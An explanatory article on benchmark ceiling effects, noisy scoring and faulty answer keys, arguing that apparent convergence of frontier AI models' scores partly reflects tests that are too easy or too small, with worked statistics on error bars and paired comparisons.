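# Ceiling Effects in AI Benchmarks and the Apparent Convergence of Frontier Models

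## Benchmarks and the claim that leading AI models are converging

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. In recent years the most capable models, usually called frontier models, have posted nearly equal scores on many of the best-known benchmarks. The models may be converging, as many analysts, investors and journalists have concluded. But scores would also be nearly equal if the tests had become too easy, because every strong model would score near the top and the results would no longer show any differences between them. Specialists in human testing call this a ceiling effect. Knowing which explanation is right would help people judge how much to pay for the best model, how close rival companies and countries are, and how fast to expect AI to advance.

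### How a benchmark produces a score

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. In the simplest case, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the percentage of right answers. MMLU, for years the standard exam for language models, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so a model that gets 12,600 of them right scores about 90%. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%, and the useful part of the scale starts there.

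Newer benchmarks have longer tasks and stricter scoring. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 programming jobs in real open-source projects, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their makers, runs each job three times. It also uses GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about 100 long professional documents, where a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion the experts wrote. The company's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine such benchmarks, with FrontierCode counting for 15% and GDP.pdf for 5%.

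Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, rates models by public vote instead of using fixed questions and an answer key. Members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site converts the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings used in chess. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A 100-point lead predicts that voters will prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, excluding ties.

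Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that developers use benchmark scores to track progress, companies use them to decide what to deploy, and governments use them to inform policy and regulation. Few buyers can try dozens of models on their own work, so a shared test gives them a common basis for comparing systems from different laboratories. In *When the Test Stops Telling the Truth*, Ghosh (2026) gives the standard warning that a benchmark is only a proxy for the ability people care about.

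### The figures behind the claim

The best-known version of the convergence claim comes from the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). In *Technical Performance* (2025), Stanford HAI reported that the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models on Arena had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. The gap between the top two fell from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024.

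The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), reports that the best models from Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) were within 22 points of each other in March 2026. A year earlier, the top four were spread across about 97 points. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%.

The percentages in these reports mean less than they seem to because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change no predicted votes, but it would cut the American lead from 2.7% to 1.6%. Predicted votes show the gaps better. A 97-point lead predicts that voters prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and a 22-point lead predicts 53%. The models have still converged by this measure, but it is less certain that voters' preferences track capability. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting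 that companies can raise their Arena standing by adapting to the platform.

Five models from three companies also scored within six points of each other on the Intelligence Index in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, against a median of 40 for models in its price class (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed at about 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day after that report, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which took third place with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

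### What people conclude from it

Investors took up the claim early. BOND, an investment firm, reproduced Stanford's Arena data in 2025 under the heading "AI Model Performance = Converging Rapidly". The usual inference is that interchangeable models will become commodities, with competition driving their price down to the cost of running them. Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, argues that this has already happened. His evidence includes a price cut of more than 80% on OpenAI's Luna model, and a fall in frontier models' share of all tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) from 53% in August to the mid-40s. But this evidence concerns buyers, who may choose a cheap model because it is good enough for the job, even where the best model is far better. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts the critics' case on price but argues that the laboratories are not doomed,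 because a company can still profit by staying ahead.

Others read the scores as showing parity. Scientific American (2025) summarized the 2025 AI Index by reporting that no single firm was pulling ahead. In November 2026, Parekh (2026) called Anthropic and OpenAI "neck and neck" in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* and gave each a model score of 174. The two companies were about three points apart on the Intelligence Index that month, so whether they appear tied depends on the scale used.

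A third inference is that progress is slowing. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) linked the closing of the gap to a phase of "diminishing technological dividends". This is the weakest of the three inferences, because a small gap between the first- and second-place models does not show how fast either is improving. The 2026 AI Index, on which the article was based, reported that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More recently, Google's best score on the Intelligence Index rose from 50 on 27 October 2026 to 61 on 18 November.

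### Three readings of a near-tie

The Mini-Mental State Examination, which doctors often use when they suspect dementia, shows how a test can fail to distinguish between people of different ability. It gives up to 30 points for tasks such as stating the date, recalling three words and copying a drawing. Most healthy adults score in the high twenties. A professor in the early stages of decline may still score 29, the same as a healthy colleague, because the questions are too easy to detect the decline. This problem is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where patients with severe dementia score close to zero and the test cannot measure further decline. The exam works well in the middle range. Testers call the ability to separate stronger from weaker test-takers discrimination, and they use the term for both whole tests and single items.

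Now suppose that two AI models score 96% and 95% on a test of 200 questions. The difference is two questions.

The two models may be equally capable. If so, a harder test should lower both scores by about the same amount, and a longer test should reduce the effect of chance but still give them similar scores.

Two models may get similar scores because the test is too easy. In that case, both can answer nearly all the questions, and only a handful are hard enough to separate them. Harder questions should widen the gap between their scores. Adding another thousand equally easy questions would help much less, since both models would get most of those right too.

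The test may also be too noisy. A different set of 200 questions might have favoured the other model, and many models give different answers when asked the same question twice. Adding questions or repeating the runs reduces this noise. With enough data, a real difference between the models settles at a stable size, while one due to chance shrinks toward zero. A harder test of the same length could still reverse the models' order by chance.

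A tie between top models can have more than one cause, since a test can be both too easy and too noisy. The score at which they tie is a first clue to the cause. Akhtar and colleagues, who examined 60 benchmarks, call a benchmark saturated only when its top models are statistically tied and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. They call a tie at lower scores stagnation, which can come from limits the models share, noise, or flaws in the test.

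GDP.pdf appears to show a tie at low scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on it in September 2026, and by November Meta's Muse Wonder Full had reached 33% and Gemini 4 Neon 33.4%. All three missed about two thirds of the marks, so the test is hardly too easy for them. But when Artificial Analysis ran Neon at a higher effort setting, which lets the model compute for longer, it scored 28.0%. The gap between two settings of one model was therefore about five points, while the three companies' models were less than one point apart. The extra computation may have lowered Neon's score, but the test has only 100 documents, so chance is at least as plausible an explanation. Repeated runs would help distinguish the two.

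### Tests that models outgrew

The history of language benchmarks makes the "too easy" explanation plausible. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, appeared in 2018 with a human baseline of 87.1, and models passed it in 2019. SuperGLUE, its harder successor, had a human baseline of 89.8, which Microsoft's DeBERTa beat in January 2021 with 90.3. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, rose from about 35% in 2021 to about 97% in 2024, according to Ghosh.

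MMLU separated the leading models for longer. Between 2020 and 2022, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, Gopher 60.0%, Chinchilla 67.5% and PaLM 69.3%. By 2024 DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from four companies, all scored between 88.5% and 88.7%. OpenAI's o1 reached 92.3% that year, and GPT-5 scored only 0.2 points higher in 2025. Some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, so the practical ceiling is below 100%, and the best models were probably close to it.

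This history is relevant to the convergence figures. Besides the Arena ratings, the 2025 AI Index compared the best American and Chinese models on four benchmarks at the end of 2023 and again a year later.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gap, end of 2023 (percentage points) | Gap, end of 2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
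| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |

In the same chapter, Stanford HAI described MMLU and HumanEval as saturated and MMMU as one of the newer, more challenging tests. The largest remaining gap was on MMMU, as one would expect if Chinese models had caught up partly because top scores on the older tests had little room to rise. Chinese models may also have been weaker at handling images, which could explain some of the gap.

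Models have also improved quickly on the replacement benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dates from 2023, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from the Intelligence Index as saturated in September 2026. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists it under "legacy evaluations" along with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When Humanity's Last Exam was new, the best system scored 8.8%, so weaker models' scores were bunched near the bottom of the scale. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of 1,000 questions from the exam.

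### What a harder test did in October 2026

Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index on 27 October 2026, and the change comes close to testing the three readings. A few days earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted. On the new version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, Gemini 4 Argon 50 and Kimi 46. Kimi went from 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 behind, and its gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

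Part of the apparent convergence is consistent with benchmarks being too easy. For CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If the 30 easy questions had stayed in and both models had solved them all, the scores would have been 84% and 78%, narrowing the gap from 11 points to 6.

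The new index differs from the old one in more than difficulty. It relies more on private questions, which companies cannot train on, so a model that had benefited from public ones would lose ground. It also added Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks on which Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Kimi still had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test that the company kept from the old version. Whatever the causes, Kimi's near-tie with the leaders depended heavily on which tests went into the average.

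The gap between the two leading American models did not widen in the same way. GPT-6 Astra was about five points behind the top score on the old index and one point behind on the new one. The simplest explanation is still that these two models are roughly equal on those tasks.

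## How a maximum score hides differences between models

Percentage scores compress the differences between models that get most of a test right, and a short formula shows by how much.

### From ability to percentage score

The formula starts from odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that gets three questions in four right has odds of 3 to 1. Statisticians often take the natural logarithm of the odds and measure the result in logits, which have no upper or lower limit, unlike percentages of correct answers. Even odds are 0 logits, and every extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

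Write θ for a model's ability and b for an item's difficulty, both in logits. The simplest model of testing assumes that the log-odds of a right answer equal θ − b. The chance of a right answer is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The graph of this formula is an S-shaped line called the logistic curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the items gets half of them right. Above that point, each equal increase in ability raises the score by less than the one before.

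| Ability above difficulty (logits) | Expected score | Gain from the last logit (points) | Error rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 26.9% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 11.9% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 4.7% | 20.1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 1.8% | 54.6 |

Two models one logit apart score 50% and 73% on a test whose difficulty matches the weaker model's ability. On a test three logits easier, they score 95.3% and 98.2%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 3, or about six questions on a test of 200, because a model that scores 95% can improve only on the one question in twenty that it misses.

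Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which reduces the effect. If half the items came from the harder test and half from the easier one, the two models would score 73% and 86%. The harder half would account for about 11.5 points of the 13-point gap.

The logit scale is a convention, though. It treats the step from 50% to 73% and the step from 95.3% to 98.2% as equal because both multiply the odds by 2.72. The two steps may not matter equally to someone using the model, and whether they do affects how best to report a result.

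### Accuracy, error rate and odds

Scores of 95.3% and 98.2% can seem close or far apart, depending on how the difference is expressed. The stronger model is 2.9 percentage points more accurate, makes 62% fewer errors, and has 2.7 times the odds of success.

Near the ceiling, relative changes in the error rate and in the odds of a correct answer give similar measures of improvement. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the error rate, and so does going from 98% to 99%. Each gain raises the log-odds by between 0.70 and 0.75, although the first is five percentage points and the second is one. At low scores, the error rate is a poor measure of improvement. A model that improves from 1% to 10% raises its odds elevenfold but cuts its errors by less than a tenth.

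Halving the error rate is the fairer description when each error has consequences. A company that puts 10,000 invoices through a model with 96% accuracy has 400 mistakes to find and fix, while a model with 98% accuracy would leave 200. The same is true of work with many steps. If one wrong step ruins a 50-step job and errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of steps right finishes 36% of the jobs, and one that gets 99% right finishes 61%.

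But comparing error rates is useful only when models make enough errors. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of September 2026, now archived because models have saturated the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45% and Grok 4.6 came third with 94.70%. Grok's error rate was 16% higher, but on a test of 198 questions, that means Gemini missed about nine and Grok about ten and a half (the half presumably comes from averaging repeated runs).

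Odds have the same weakness. On a test of 200 questions, one more right answer raises a model's score by 0.02 logits if it already has 100 right, and by 0.7 logits if it has 198. Any scale that magnifies real differences near the top of the range also magnifies differences due to luck.

### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions

A recorded error may also come from a flaw in the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) gives two examples. One GSM8K problem asks how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The official answer is 150, but the correct answer is 240. Another problem charges $15 for the first of three paid hours in a carriage and says that "each hour after that is twice the cost". The official answer is $75, but if the price doubles every hour, the answer is $105. About 80% of models read it that way.

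Suppose that 3% of a test's answer keys are wrong and that no model ever matches a wrong key by chance. The highest possible score is then 97%, and the formula becomes

P = 0.97 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

With the faulty keys, the models that scored 95.3% and 98.2% score 92.4% and 95.3%. The gap is still about 3 points, but the recorded error rates are 7.6% and 4.7%, so the stronger model seems to make 38% fewer errors than the weaker one, when it actually makes 62% fewer. Converting these scores to logits without correcting for the faulty keys would put the models half a logit apart instead of one.

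Ambiguous questions lower the ceiling less than wrong answer keys do. If a question has two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, even a perfect model may get it right only half the time. If 6% of a benchmark's questions were like this, the model would lose 3 points. Ghosh estimates that about 6% of MMLU questions have wrong keys, which alone would put the ceiling near 94%, less than two points above GPT-5's score.

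### Finding faulty questions from the models' answers

Land and Bikel, of the software company Writer, looked for questions that strong models get "wrong" more often than weak ones. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice exams (GPQA Diamond and versions of GSM8K and MATH). The other four are preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request.

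Their method uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together, and a more flexible version of the logistic curve:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a is the steepness of the curve, and c is the floor, which allows for lucky guesses. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. Land and Bikel estimated the models' abilities from items whose results agreed with the overall ranking. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with d set to 1, so that agreement with the key rises toward certainty as models get stronger, and once with d set to 0, so that it falls toward zero. Their forced-ceiling indicator measures how much better the falling curve fits than the rising one, and a positive value suggests a wrong key.

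The indicator was positive for 874 items, about 5% of those Land and Bikel fitted. To check these items, they had GPT-5.4 weigh the reasons that other models gave for and against each official answer. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those where either answer was defensible, 95% had a wrong official answer. Across all 874, the official answer was wrong or debatable for 81%, compared with 3% of the items with a negative value. If those rates are accurate, 6% to 7% of all the items were faulty, and the indicator missed about four in ten of them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes an earlier statistical screen of nine benchmarks, likewise reports that no single method caught every invalid question in GSM8K.

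The share of items with a positive value varied widely around the average. It was below 1% for GSM8K and MATH, 4% for GPQA Diamond, 14% for the knowledge questions in JudgeBench and 32% for the hard chat questions in RM-Bench. RM-Bench pairs a short good response with a longer flawed one, but the short response sometimes leaves out what the user asked for. Other errors came from older benchmarks. For example, JudgeBench includes a mistake from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key gives a distance as 198.7 metres instead of 209.1.

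One weakness of the check is that GPT-5.4 may share the mistakes of other strong models. Removing it from the group of 114 hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that does not rule out errors that all the models share. A hard question with an attractive wrong answer can also produce a falling curve, because weak models guess while strong ones choose that answer. Land and Bikel think this may explain the six suspicious items in GPQA Diamond, and they recommend using the indicator to choose which items people should review. The indicator also needs many models. With only seven, its precision on the 100 most suspicious items dropped from 98% to 71%.

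A model that has learned a benchmark's wrong answer keys can score above the ceiling that those errors impose on other models. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that rates other models' responses, matched 78% of the suspicious keys in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on those benchmarks or on data derived from them.

### Faults in the hardest benchmarks

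Few people can check the hardest questions, and audits of such tests have found far more faults. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems when it wrote *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, and allowed for 10% to be cautious. Its June 2026 update, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

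A benchmark's ceiling can be higher than its share of faulty items suggests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. If all of those were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, but the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This is partly because broken tasks can be too lenient as well as too strict. Some tests reject correct programs because they require details missing from the instructions, while others check so little that incomplete programs pass.

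Faulty marking can also hide a gap between models or create one. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks. The reviewers classified 308 errors and attributed only 19 to the model and the rest to bad questions, wrong official answers or faulty grading. The team then retested the models on the questions that the reviewers had kept or repaired.

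| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, before → after | Claude Fable 5, before → after | Gemini 3.1 Pro, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CritPt | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

On PHYBench, correction reduced the spread between the models from 20 points to less than 3. The original grading program compared formulas by their form, so it gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. On CritPt, correction widened the spread from 15 points to 33.

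These comparisons have flaws. For PHYBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so removing the faulty ones favoured that model. They checked CritPt questions regardless of the result, but Gemini worked without the software tools that the other two models had. Ansari and colleagues didn't have CritPt's official answers, so they derived their own. By their marking, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% before they repaired any questions, so most of the rise in its score came from the change in marking.

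### Very hard tests

The logistic curve flattens at the bottom as well as at the top. Suppose that a new test's difficulty is four logits above the best model's ability, and that the best model improves by one logit every year. Its yearly scores would be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. There would seem to be almost no progress for the first two years. Over the next four, the score would rise from 12% to 88%, and then progress would seem to stall.

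Two models that are a logit apart can therefore look tied on a test that is much too hard for them. At four and three logits below the test's difficulty, they score 2% and 5%. If the test is multiple choice with four options, guessing raises their scores to about 26% and 29% and narrows the gap.

Models can also score low because a benchmark contains errors, so it is worth checking for these before attributing low scores to difficulty. On PRISM-Physics, another benchmark that Ansari and colleagues reviewed, the three models initially scored between 7.5% and 13%. After correction, they scored between 85% and 95%.

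### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued for years about whether sudden gains from a benchmark's floor are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from small models could not predict such abilities. The claim worried people who study AI safety, since a dangerous ability might appear in a larger model without warning.

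Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, and errors are independent, its score is p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

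Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects results, using GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on long answers jumped with model size when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of changes needed to correct them. The researchers also added more questions, because a short test can't measure very low accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually get zero on 100 questions. With enough questions, every model in the family scored above chance.

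One analysis of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which mark an answer either right or wrong. The analysis relied partly on a statistic that divides the total improvement in score by the typical change from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5 on this statistic, far below the cut-off of 100, despite the obvious jump at the end.

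Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the most direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and compared each model's task scores with its pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text. On eight of twelve tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually.

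Du and colleagues saw the same threshold on MMLU when they measured the probability a model gave to the right option, a measure that can show even slight progress. The Brier score, another continuous measure, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns to the options, and Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make jumps in performance disappear. But even without any ability to pick the right answer, a model can improve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly over the four options. Du and colleagues' models had not yet beaten the score for an even spread when the loss reached 2.2. Their result is good evidence for a real floor on these tasks, but weaker evidence for a sudden leap, because the scores climbed gradually afterwards.

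Later work found sharper changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models learned addition from different random starting points. Only some learned to handle longer sums, and the results still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs.

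A jump in scores may matter to users even when the metric explains it. Somebody who needs a correct five-digit number gets little from four correct digits, so a rise from 3% to 59% is a large practical change. But the 3% score is a poor guide to how much a model must improve to reach 59%. All-or-nothing scoring on current benchmarks such as GDP.pdf raises the same problem. If each task had ten independent criteria, a model that met each criterion 90% of the time would pass 35% of tasks, while one that met each 95% of the time would pass 60%.

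Finer scores can often give earlier warning. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment with 25 sets of training text in which continuous metrics made results on five benchmarks, including MMLU, more than 80% predictable from models that used 0.01% of the target computing power. This is hard to reconcile with the flat stretch that Du and colleagues found, unless the two teams' metrics measured different things.

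## When two top scores can be told apart

Near the ceiling, a handful of questions can decide which of two strong models ranks higher. Whether that ranking reflects a real difference between them depends on how much luck could have changed each score.

### The margin of error on a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that its makers could have written. The aim is to estimate p, the share of the whole pool a model would get right, from its score on the benchmark. A different sample would have given a slightly different score.

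If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a single result lies 1 − p from the average with probability p, and p from it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, called the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent questions divides the variance by n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true value:

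SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 94% has a standard error of 1.7 points. The model's true value could plausibly be anywhere from 90.7% to 97.3%.

If the results of two models are independent, the variances of their scores add up:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For two models scoring near 94%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.4 points. The scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 4.7 points, to be told apart at 95% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Grok 4.6 by 0.75 points on GPQA Diamond.

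The same formula gives the number of questions that a comparison needs:

n = 1.96² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

A benchmark needs about 2,600 questions for an observed gap between 96% and 97% to be statistically significant. A true gap of one point would still fail to reach significance about half the time, because luck makes the observed gap smaller than the true one as often as larger. Detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about 5,300 questions.

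Scores near the ceiling are less noisy than scores in the middle, where confirming a one-point gap would take about 19,000 questions. But as scores approach the ceiling, the gap between two models shrinks faster than the noise. For two models one logit apart, confirming the gap takes about 32 questions when they score 50% and 73%, but about 280 when the test is so easy that they score 95.3% and 98.2%.

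*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these formulas tend to give error bars that are much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case, they give a standard error of zero for a model that gets all 198 questions right, even though a model that fails 1.5% of the question pool would have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

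Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. MGSM, a test of school arithmetic, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. A model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has many questions about each reading passage, it tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

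### Comparing models question by question

The figure of 4.7 points doesn't account for the fact that the two models are usually tested on the same questions. Suppose both get 183 of the 198 right and both miss nine. On the other six, model A is right and model B is wrong. The scores are 95.5% and 92.4%, a gap of 3 points, which is too small to count if the results are treated as independent. But if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. All six would favor the same model only 3% of the time, so A is probably better.

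If two equally good models differ on five questions, with one right and the other wrong on each, there is a 6% chance that the same model is right on all five. That misses the usual 5% threshold, so it takes at least six such questions to tell two models apart. On a single run of 198 questions, six questions is about 3 points, so comparing right and wrong answers cannot separate models that are closer than that. Separating 96% from 97% takes at least 600 questions, and more if the weaker model gets any question right that the stronger one gets wrong.

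Real models are less orderly. The general formula for a paired comparison is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the last term, the covariance, is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference was about the same as the ordinary standard error of a single score. By this rule of thumb, two models near 94% on 198 questions must differ by about 3.3 points instead of 4.7, and separating 96% from 97% takes about 1,300 questions instead of 2,600.

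Anyone can do this calculation if the testers publish each model's result on each question. A leaderboard that gives only averages doesn't allow it.

### Repeated runs

Wang calls the variation in a model's answers to the same question prediction noise, and the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. Running a model K times on every question and averaging the results divides the variance from prediction noise by K but leaves the data noise unchanged.

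In most of Wang's paired comparisons, prediction noise was the larger of the two, so repeated runs help a lot. Wang gives approximate figures for models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks.

| Method | Difference needed at 95% confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 8 |
| Paired, averaged runs | 2–4 |

The first few runs help most. Miller works through a case in which the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. A second run cuts the variance of a model's score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In a related example with 198 questions, Miller calculates the smallest gap that a paired comparison would detect four times in five. Ten runs reduce it from 13.2 points to 7.5. (Both figures are slightly high because of a slip in the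 arithmetic. On Miller's assumptions they should be 12.9 and 6.8.)

Some testers rerun the same questions several times and report only the spread between runs. Wang objects that this leaves out the data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Reruns can show that one model is reliably better on those particular questions, but the order might change on another set of equally good ones. This matters less if the goal is to answer those specific questions, as with a list of famous unsolved problems.

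On the 100 documents of GDP.pdf, two models scoring around 33% in one run each would need to differ by about 13 points to be told apart, or about 9 by Wang's rule of thumb. The near-tie between the OpenAI, Meta and Google models on that test is therefore weak evidence about their relative ability, and Gemini 4 Neon's drop at a higher effort setting could easily be due to chance.

### A survey of 60 benchmarks

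Akhtar and colleagues conducted the largest study of how often top scores bunch together. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, usable leaderboards and, in most cases, appearances in at least five reports, then added a few, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties and the scores of its top five models.

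To grade saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first and fifth model by the standard error of that gap, and call the result R. The saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index equals 1 when all five scores are the same and approaches 0 as they spread out. An index of 0.7 or more counts as "high" saturation and 0.9 or more as "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

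*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a simpler measure, calling a benchmark saturated when the spread of scores among models of the same period approaches zero. This definition doesn't account for noise, so a one-point spread counts the same on 100 questions as on 10,000.

The index accounts for noise, but it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models tie well below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, has an index of 0.99 although its leaders score only about 79%. In their data, the top five scores on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, giving an index of almost 0.9. The best score has since passed 95%, so those models were not at the ceiling. The 29 benchmarks are better described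 as having close top scores, for whatever reason.

Old leaderboards can also be out of date. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers published no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so the top five on an older test may be last year's models.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues also tested several common beliefs about what keeps a benchmark useful.

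| Property | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those over five | The trend was not statistically significant |
| Number of items | Larger tests were less saturated | The index itself depends on test size |
| Private questions | No significant difference between 52 public and 8 private benchmarks | Very few private benchmarks |
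| Answer format | No meaningful difference between 28 closed formats, such as multiple choice, and 31 open ones | None reported; the groups were similar in age |
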